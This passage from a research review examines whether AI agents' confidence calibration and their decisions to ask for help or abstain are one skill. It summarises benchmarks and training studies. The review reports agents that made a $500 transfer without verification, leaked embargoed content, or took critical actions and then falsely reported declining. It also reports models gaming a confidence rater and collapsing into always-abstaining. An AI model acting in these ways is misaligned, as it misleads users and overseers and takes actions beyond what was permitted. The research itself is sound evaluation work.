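| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
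| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The drop in solved tasks overstates how poorly the agents asked questions, because an agent that misses a single gap fails the whole task. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on about 36% of tasks. That is close to the 39.3% of database tasks it actually solved. Recall therefore better measures how often the agents asked when they needed to, and none of these four models reached 40% recall on the coding tasks.

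The GPT models asked few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one per database task, and since a question can resolve only one gap, it could have resolved at most about a quarter of the gaps. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, did better. In Trinh and colleagues' longer list of results, it has a recall of 53% over both kinds of task, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4, and it solved 32% of the coding tasks, compared with 1%.

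Trinh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 classify more than 3,600 failed attempts by agents. They conclude that detecting uncertainty and resolving it are separable skills. The GPT models mostly went wrong without noticing a gap. GPT-5.4, for example, had to find mentorship badges but searched for any badge. Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was in trouble, but in 45% of its database failures that involved pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information, it recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. In Nelson and Narens' terms, the GPT failures look like failures of monitoring and Claude Opus's like failures of control.

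The 45% is much weaker evidence than it appears. It represents 9 of 20 failed attempts in which Claude did not have the ask_human tool, so it could not have asked. With the tool, the same label applied to 8 of 20 failures by Claude, 12 of 34 by GPT-5.3-Codex, 11 of 35 by Gemini and 6 of 21 by GPT-5.4, so the models differed less than the contrast suggests. When Trinh and colleagues read attempts themselves, they found that only Claude ever stated outright that a task was infeasible, which supports the contrast but doesn't give a rate. Claude Sonnet 4 gave nearly the same classifications when it repeated the work, which shows that it was consistent, though not that it was right. The researchers checked random samples by hand.

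The experiment didn't measure confidence, which is a more serious problem for deciding whether knowing when to ask for help and calibrated confidence are the same capacity. GPT-5.4 never mentioned the missing word, but it might have given a low figure if asked how likely its answer was to satisfy the user. The transcript would be the same whether an agent had no doubt or had a doubt it didn't mention. To distinguish these cases, researchers could record the agent's stated confidence just before each submission, using a separate call so that the request doesn't prompt it to ask for help.

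*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer cases of noticing without acting, because its agents could always decline. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each made a $500 transfer after acknowledging that the tool for verifying it was missing. GPT-5.4 quoted a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. On tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of failures to stop came after a tool had returned that reason to the agent. This figure includes agents that read the reason without understanding it.

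### Stopping and acting

AgentAbstain consists of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, and the tasks in each pair differ in one detail. In one pair, for example, the first task is to check that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and write a briefing from it. In the second, the file is dated 2024 but the official register gives 2025. The agent should complete the first task, but in the second it should refuse or ask for clarification before taking any critical action. It passes the pair only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that chooses at random whether to act would average at most 25%.

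None of the 17 models passed 60% of the pairs. They acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and held back correctly on 59.1% of those they should not have. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first, at 59.5% and 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly more often (90.5% to Claude's 76.5%), while Claude held back correctly more often (79.0% to Gemini's 65.4%). Two models that are about equally good at telling the tasks apart but have different thresholds for acting would produce this pattern.

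Liu and colleagues argue that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. Within each model, they correlated success on the two halves of a pair. The correlation averaged −0.10 and was negative for 15 of the 17 models. But the two abilities can overlap a good deal even when the correlation is near zero, because a tendency to act on certain kinds of task helps with one half of the pair and hurts with the other.

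A hypothetical agent faces routine-looking tasks half the time and odd-looking tasks the other half. On routine-looking tasks, it acts 95% of the time when it should and 60% of the time when it shouldn't. On odd-looking tasks, it acts 70% and 20% of the time, respectively. In both groups it can partly tell when it should act. Yet the correlation between its success at acting when it should and its success at holding back when it shouldn't is about −0.13, because it is more likely to act on routine-looking tasks whether or not it should. The measured correlations therefore fit an agent with one signal and a shifting threshold as well as they fit an agent with two separate abilities.

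Changes between generations of models are better evidence that developers can improve either acting or holding back without improving the other. Newer Claude models improved by 13 percentage points at holding back correctly, and newer Gemini models by 22. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models became better at acting and worse at holding back, although a lower threshold for acting would also raise the first score and reduce the second.

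The agents took little account of stakes. About half of the tasks would change something in the environment, for example by sending an email or deleting a file, and the other half required only a report. GPT-5.4, which judged the responses, classified 63.0% as refusals on tasks that would change something and 62.0% on tasks that required only a report. RiskEval similarly found that models hardly changed how often they abstained when the penalty for an error rose, and the agents here did not have to calculate a threshold from a formula.

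Agents sometimes recognised a problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of runs where they should have held back, agents took the critical action and then reported that they had declined. A confidence estimate that becomes accurate only after the cancellation would be useless for deciding whether to cancel, even though it would score well on calibration.

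### Choosing what to ask

An agent can know that it lacks information and still ask about the wrong things. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Gemini asked 6.6 questions per task and Claude asked 4.5. They resolved about the same share of the information gaps, but only 36% of Gemini's questions targeted a gap, compared with 54% of Claude's.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, assigning nurses and blending sweets. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, gives the agent a request and some incomplete or outdated records. An operator knows what has changed today but reveals a fact only when the agent asks about the specific person or object it concerns. An optimisation program with all the facts then checks the agent's plan. A plan that cannot be carried out has a loss of 1. A workable plan that earns 20% less than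 the best possible profit has a loss of 0.2, and no plan can lose more than 1.

The same program calculates how much each hidden fact matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the problem without fact $h$ and $\theta_h$ the problem with it, and let $\ell$ be the loss of a plan $x$. The value of knowing the fact is

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta_0),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\}$$

$\Delta_h$ is the loss the agent risks, even with the safest plan, if it doesn't know which problem it faces. If one plan is best for both problems, $\Delta_h$ is zero and the agent has no reason to ask.

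In the sweet-blending task, the best possible profit today is $2,800. An agent that had only the price of glucose syrup wrong would expect $3,250 but choose the same blend, so learning the correct price has a value of zero. An agent that had only the price of maltose wrong would expect $5,110 and choose a worse blend, so learning that price has a value of 0.093. An agent can therefore misjudge its profit and still choose the best blend. If it asks whenever it is unsure of a fact, many of its questions will be about details, like the price of glucose syrup, that don't affect its choice.

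Tang and colleagues pair many of the important facts with others that sound equally important but don't affect the best plan. In one task, vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only the first deadline changes the routes. The table compares four models' first plans when they were given all the facts and when they had to ask. The last two columns show which facts they asked about.

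| Model | Questions per task | Loss, all facts given | Loss, must ask | Asked about: important facts | Asked about: twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 2% | 0% |

Most of the loss came from plans that were impossible to carry out. The share of impossible first plans was 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts and 58% to 98% when they had to ask. The three models that asked regularly were only slightly more likely to ask about an important fact than about a twin. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task, but its questions covered only 24% of the important facts and 21% of the twins.

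The instructions told the agents that their first plan would count and that they should ask before planning, so the models that frequently asked questions had a reason to ask. But they were apparently bad at working out which answers would change the plan. That ability differs from both confidence and the threshold for deferring. A perfectly calibrated agent could know that its plan has only a 5% chance of working and still not know whether to ask about vehicle 1 or vehicle 2.

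The absolute failure rates are hard to apply to ordinary use because the operator is so strict. A real dispatcher asked "Is anything different today?" would probably mention the broken-down truck, but this operator would reveal nothing. The comparison with twins is more reliable because the same rule applies to both kinds of fact, though it rests on a single run of each task.

People are also less helpful than simulated users at correcting a wrong plan. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore made the simulated operator behave more like the people. Feedback still helped a great deal. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, but its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after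 the operator rejected its plans. Scoring only the final result would credit the model for help it had not sought.

### Confidence that changes during the work

Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without letting it look at the databases. It could still ask questions, but its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The model could discover most of the reasons to ask only by doing the work, so an estimate of success made at the start would have missed them.

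Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as a problem of when to stop. A small model writes an answer token by token and can hand the task to a stronger model at any point. Each token provides a signal $e$, such as how evenly the model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens. A belief $B_t$, the estimated chance that the finished answer will be right, changes with every signal:

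$$\log\frac{B_t}{1-B_t} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{s \le t}\lambda(e_s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the small model's usual success rate, and $\lambda(e)$ is the logarithm of how many times more common the signal is in successful answers than in failed ones. $\lambda(e)$ has to be learned from marked examples. The raw signal cannot be used as the belief, because a model can write a wrong answer with high token probabilities throughout.

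If the only choice is between handing over now and finishing alone, the small model should hand over when

$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}$$

where $q$ is the stronger model's chance of being right, $\gamma$ the cost of handing over, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer, $\kappa$ the cost of each further token and $T$ the length of the answer. In Shaikh's simulation, the stronger model is right 90% of the time, handing over costs 0.15, a wrong answer costs 1 and each of the 40 tokens costs 0.002. The threshold is then 83% at the first token and 75% at the last. Since the small model starts with a belief of only 60%, it hands over most tasks almost immediately.

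This rule ignores what the model could learn by continuing. When Shaikh included the value of that information, the threshold stayed between 2% and 8% for most of the answer and jumped to 75% at the end. A model with a belief of 50% should therefore continue in the middle of an answer but hand over at the end. With the improved rule, the model handed over 40% of the tasks instead of 68%, and the share of right answers rose from 93.4% to 96.0%. Any comparison of an agent's confidence with its requests for help has to account for how far along the work is, because otherwise sensible waiting will look like a failure to act on doubt.

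Shaikh concludes that calibration matters more than the decision rule. For the simpler rule, using an estimated belief $\hat{B}_t$ instead of the best available one, $B_t$, adds an expected loss of at most $L\,\mathbb{E}|B_t - \hat{B}_t|$. "Calibration" here means more than a low expected calibration error (ECE). Shaikh points out that a belief can have a low ECE and still ignore useful evidence, as the imaginary model B's constant 60% confidence does. Keeping the bound small therefore also requires good discrimination.

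A test on real models paired the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder with its stronger 7-billion-parameter version. The small model solved 62.3% of 257 short programming tasks and the larger one 80.9%. Shaikh trained a logistic regression to predict the small model's success from running averages of three token signals. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the beginning of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so the signals carried information about eventual success. But although failed answers generally had more uncertain tokens, this difference disappeared and briefly reversed between about 25% and 55% of the way through.

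Handing over whenever the belief fell below 50% moved 37% of the tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Accuracy rose to 74.7%. Waiting for complete answers before choosing which to hand over reached 75.0% but used 43% more tokens. The saving in computation may be quite different, because Shaikh counts all tokens equally, although each token from the larger model takes several times as much computation as one from the smaller model. Shaikh also chose the thresholds for this comparison using results on the same tasks. The test used a single threshold throughout, so it doesn't show whether the more elaborate rule works on real models.

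As with the probes described earlier, a rule outside the model made the decision, so the result doesn't show that the model would use these signals itself. The programming tasks were also complete as written. The signals helped predict whether the small model could write a program, but that gives little evidence about whether they would detect a missing definition, such as what counts as a quick pit stop.

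### How often current models guess

Several coding products already let the agent consult its user. Trinh and colleagues mention a question tool in Claude Code and interactive modes in Codex and Cursor. For factual questions, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes figures on how often current models answer when they should have declined. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

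$$\text{guess rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. It leaves out right answers and measures how many of the remaining questions the model got wrong instead of declining or answering in part. The differences between leading models are very large:

| Model | Guess rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
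| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Claude figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum reasoning effort, and the Gemini models ran at "high". In UtilityBench, reasoning made models less likely to refuse, so the effort setting may explain some of the differences.

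The guess rates in this table depend partly on how sure a model must be before it answers, so they shouldn't be read as a ranking by self-knowledge. A perfectly calibrated model might face 100 questions, with 90% confidence in its answers to 50 of them and 30% in its answers to the other 50. If it answers everything, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and its guess rate is 100%. If it answers only when it is more than half sure, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines 50, so its guess rate is 5 out of 55, or 9%. Changing the threshold alone, with the same confidence in each answer, can produce a wider gap than the one between Astra and Argon.

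Not every wrong answer is a guess, either. The five remaining errors in the example are answers the model had good reason to give, and a model that is certain of something false raises its guess rate without guessing. A high guess rate can therefore come from a low threshold, overconfidence or poor discrimination. The scores use only counts of right, wrong, partial and missing answers, so they cannot distinguish these causes.

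Benchmarks can show how a model's policy on when to guess affects its score. Besides guess rates, Artificial Analysis publishes a net score that adds a point for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. Together with the guess rates, these scores imply that Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus answers more questions correctly, but Carbon scores higher because it makes far fewer errors. If the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, Opus would score higher.

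A developer's newer models can also differ from its older ones in accuracy and in how often they guess. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, Claude 4.1 Opus came first because of its low guess rate, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked where they did mainly because of how many questions they got right. A year later, Anthropic's models have the highest accuracy, and Opus 5.5 guesses on half of the questions it doesn't get right. The comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. It still suggests that a guess rate reflects how a developer trained a particular model more than any stable relationship between how much models know and how often they hold back from guessing.

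Factual questions also leave out the doubt that matters most for agents, which is doubt about what the user wants. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what its user wants. This is one commentator's impression, and the 59% neither supports nor contradicts it, because every question in the test has the same correct answer whoever asks.

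## Whether training one ability improves the other

If calibrated confidence and good deferral are the same skill, training a model on one should improve the other without separate training. But training can also improve the model's answers or make it more likely to defer on everything, and either effect can look like transfer between the two abilities.

Few studies measure both confidence and deferral before and after training. In the clearest experiment, by You and colleagues, training models on when to consult an expert greatly improved those decisions but hardly changed the models' expected calibration error (ECE). Most other studies train and measure only one ability, so their evidence is indirect.

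### Learning to ask

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3 32B to use HiL-Bench's ask_human tool. They trained one copy on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and held back 30 tasks of each kind for testing. The agent received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a planted gap, and a penalty of 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or about a gap it had already resolved. At the end of each task, it also received a reward equal to the share of the gaps it had found.

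Each copy found more of the gaps in new tasks of the kind it was trained on, and more of its questions were about those gaps. It also solved more tasks, although the reward did not depend on solving them. Training on database tasks also improved the questions asked on coding tasks, and vice versa, but these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it".

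The reward also encourages a greater readiness to ask. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. A question with a chance $p$ of finding one therefore pays when

$$0.55p - 0.1(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 0.15$$

An agent gains by asking even if five in six of its questions find no gap. However, precision rose, and greater readiness to ask is not enough to explain that result. An agent that only lowered its threshold for asking would ask about less likely gaps, so its precision would normally fall.

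Better phrasing of questions could explain a rise in both precision and recall. The tool treats broad questions as irrelevant and credits each question with at most one gap, so an agent that already suspected something was missing could score higher by asking one narrow question at a time. That habit would carry over from databases to code because the tool is the same. The agent also never practiced on complete tasks, since the tasks contain several gaps by design, and it may have learned only that tasks in this setting are missing about four facts. Complete tasks would test this, because an agent that detects real gaps should ask no questions on them.

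The experiment did not measure confidence, so it can't show whether calibration improved along with asking. Trinh and colleagues call the trained behaviour "calibrated help-seeking", but they mean the precision and recall of the questions.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Ordinary training for reasoning gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so a model loses nothing by guessing or by overstating its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

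$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term disappears when the model states the true chance that its answer is right, so honesty is optimal. The remaining term, $p^2$, is largest for the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49 if the model states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

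Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. Its accuracy was about the same as that of a model trained for right answers alone (62.1% against 63.0%), but its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50. On six other question sets, its ECE was 0.21 instead of 0.46 and its AUROC was 0.68 instead of 0.50. The gain in AUROC matters most for deferral, but the calibration reward that Wang, Luo and colleagues used lowered the ECE without raising the AUROC.

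Damani and colleagues' main experiments do not test whether the model abstains more after this training. The reward formula suggests that it would not. If the grader marks "I don't know" as wrong, a model that abstains with zero confidence earns zero. If the model instead gives an answer that has probability $p$ of being correct, and reports that probability as its confidence, it earns $p^2$ on average, which is positive even for a wild guess. The reward therefore encourages the model to guess and to say that the guess is probably wrong.

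Doubling the Brier penalty reverses this. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also tested this change in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Honest confidence is still optimal, but the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. The model then does better by giving up and stating zero confidence. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 3B on the same kind of multi-paragraph questions, which are harder when relevant paragraphs are missing.

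| Reward | Right, easy | Right, medium | Right, hard | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.551 | 0.53 |
| With the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.064 | 0.75 |
| With twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.041 | 0.89 |

Both penalties produced good calibration. With the single penalty, accuracy hardly changed, so the model cannot have given up on many questions it had a chance of getting right. With the double penalty, the model lost more than half of its right answers on hard questions. Some of these losses may be deliberate wrong answers, which earn the same reward as abstentions under the double penalty. But Tan and colleagues also measured abstention itself in another model, Qwen3 4B, which abstained on 3% of easy questions and 53% of hard ones after training with the double penalty.

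This is the best evidence that calibration training does not also teach models to abstain. Whether the models abstained depended on whether the reward made it worthwhile. They abstained mostly on hard questions, so abstention used some of the same information as confidence. However, the AUROC of 0.89 is inflated because each abstention with zero confidence counts as an error that the model detected.

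### Turning better confidence into decisions

Better confidence estimates can improve deferral when a rule outside the model makes the decision. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) kept Qwen3-14B's answers fixed and trained a separate selector to estimate the probability that each was right. The system showed an answer only if this estimate exceeded 65% or 85%, depending on the threshold used. On TriviaQA, the selector distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the model's own estimate. The share of answers shown rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among them fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

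The gain was less useful on another question set, NQ-Open. The selector's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.65, but the system still scored lower than one that abstained on every question. Terven and colleagues had calibrated both estimates on TriviaQA, where the questions were easier for the model. At the 65% threshold, 46% of the answers the selector accepted on NQ-Open were wrong, when at most 35% should have been.

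Calibration can carry over to new subjects. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained only on mathematics gave much better calibrated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, although it answered very few of them correctly. The model's answer is replaced with a refusal when its stated confidence falls below a fixed threshold, so any improvement in abstention comes from that rule and not from a choice by the model.

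Training a model to predict its own accuracy may not teach it to recognize its errors in other domains. Yax and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions like those in training, but in other domains it tracked how consistently they would pick the same option. A model that picks the same wrong option every time would therefore be confident in it, and a deferral rule based on that confidence would not catch the error.

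### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also train abstention directly. R-Tuning, a form of refusal-aware tuning, identifies the training questions that a model cannot answer and teaches it to express uncertainty on them. TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method, gives one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and minus one for an error. Either method may reduce errors by improving the model's answers, without making it better at choosing which ones to withhold.

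Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects. They compare a trained model with the original model plus an outside confidence threshold, set so that both answer the same share of questions. If $r_0$ is the original error rate and $k$ is the coverage, the new error rate is

$$r(k) = \frac{r_0}{k} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-k}{k}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

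$G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of questions with withheld answers that the original model got wrong. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it withholds answers to 20 questions, 15 of which it originally got wrong, and corrects a net 5 of the rest. That leaves 20 errors in 80 answers, or 25%.

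Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three question sets. Of the questions that the models declined to answer after TruthRL training, the original models had answered an average of 84.3% incorrectly. When a confidence threshold was used to decide which questions to withhold, the figure was 59.5% with token probabilities and 84.6% with semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning). TruthRL's abstentions were therefore about as selective as those from a good confidence measure applied to the original models, and its remaining advantage came from better answers. TruthRL may have taught the models to act on information they already had, although equal selectivity doesn't prove that they used the same information.

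The training did not teach the models to respond properly to incentives. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining earns $a$, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct is above $(1+a)/2$. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 should therefore put the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately with each reward, it answered 52%, 51% and 47% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards.

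Terven and colleagues identify one reason penalties can have so little effect. Reinforcement learning of this type samples several responses to a question and strengthens those that score above the average of the others. Under their scoring rule, if every sampled response is an answer, a higher penalty lowers all the rewards equally, so the comparison stays the same. The model learns about the penalty only from questions where it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains. In their runs, raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced coverage on TriviaQA by 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 points in a control run whose reward ignored the threshold.

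Training that penalises errors can also produce the opposite failure, a model that always abstains. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how such training can collapse, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes the resulting behaviour. Both failures are avoidable. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a method that trains one model to answer or abstain according to a stated target, with fine control and without an external decision system.

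Training a model to abstain need not cause severe over-refusal. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain on unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. Compared with supervised training alone, reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy on answerable questions and only slightly increased the number it wrongly refused. *Abstain-R1* calls this a better-calibrated trade-off, but the trade-off is between answering and abstaining, so the result does not show whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

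Training can also change how a model expresses doubt without changing the judgement behind it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an initial reward with separate levels for confident and hedged answers. Another model rated how confident each response sounded, and the trained model learned to exploit those ratings. After a switch to a different reward, confident errors fell during training while accuracy on questions within the model's knowledge stayed roughly stable.

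Evidence on transfer to new material is mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction tuning for abstention generalised poorly across domains. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports that a probe trained to abstain on one dataset still ranked questions well on another, with an AUROC of 0.93. Its decisions transferred poorly, with the losses coming from the answers and the decision rule.

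### What reasoning training does to both

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models abstain from answering when they should, using 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing information or false premises. Training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects developers train reasoning models on most. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones.

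Damani and colleagues found that training for right answers alone also makes a model's confidence less reliable. On new question sets, it raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 and lowered the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.50. The same kind of training therefore made both abilities worse. We would expect this if they were a single skill, but the training could also have damaged each separately, because a reward for right answers gives no credit for abstaining or admitting doubt.

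Later work suggests that much of the damage is to how models use the information they have. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate when a problem has no solution, but the models still fail to abstain. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training Llama 3.1 8B for accuracy often made its token probabilities and other untrained confidence measures worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The performance of a probe refitted after training stayed comparatively stable, so the activations still contained most of the information. The loss of abstention is also partly reversible. The Beam developers found that more reasoning led to fewer abstentions, even on unanswerable questions, and that training for abstention seemed to reduce this effect.

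### Transfer between two confidence tasks

In the closest controlled test of transfer, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*) trained GPT-4.1-mini to express confidence in one of two ways, either by rating its confidence in one answer or by choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right. The second task resembles deciding which question to delegate. The training targets were based on how often the model's repeated answers agreed. Accuracy hardly changed. The table averages their results over three sets of questions on subjects absent from training (common misconceptions, medicine and law).

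| Training | AUROC of confidence ratings for correctness | AUROC of choices between two questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Confidence ratings | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Choices between questions | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The last column shows how reliably the model chose the question on which its repeated answers agreed more. Training on either task improved performance on that task and slightly worsened it on the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines instead of two ways to express one signal. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks together improved both. They interpret this as a sign of partly shared representations, though more varied training data could also have helped. In Llama 3.1 70B, joint training improved the ratings but produced worse choices than training on choices alone.

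These results are stronger evidence against a single skill than against a shared representation. Training may have taught the model to turn one internal signal into a number, which would not help it turn the same signal into a choice. If practice at rating confidence doesn't even help a model compare its confidence in two questions, it may well not help the model decide when to ask for help.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

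A decisive experiment would train three copies of one model on the same questions. The first would learn to state accurate confidence, using Damani and colleagues' reward, with no option to defer. The second would learn to answer or defer under a penalty, without stating its confidence. The third, a control, would be trained only to answer correctly.

All three copies would then judge the same answers, written by the original model on subjects absent from training, so that accuracy would be the same for each copy. As in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the researchers would measure confidence in one run, without an option to abstain, and record the decision to commit or abstain in another. They would vary the penalty and compare the copies when they commit to the same share of answers, so that abstaining more often would not count as an improvement.

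If confidence and deferral are one skill, the answers the first copy withholds should be wrong more often than those the control withholds, and the second copy's confidence should have a higher AUROC than the control's. If only coverage changes, training has moved the threshold for answering.

Steyvers and colleagues found little transfer even between two confidence tasks, so if confidence training failed to improve deferral, that alone would not show that the two are separate skills. The researchers should therefore also ask each copy which of two answers is more likely to be right. If confidence training improved these choices but not deferral, that would be good evidence for separate skills. If it improved neither, the training would have been too narrow to test the question.

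Testing help requests would require more tasks, some with no missing information and others that leave the model unsure about something the user cannot resolve. A model that has only become more willing to ask would ask for help on both kinds.
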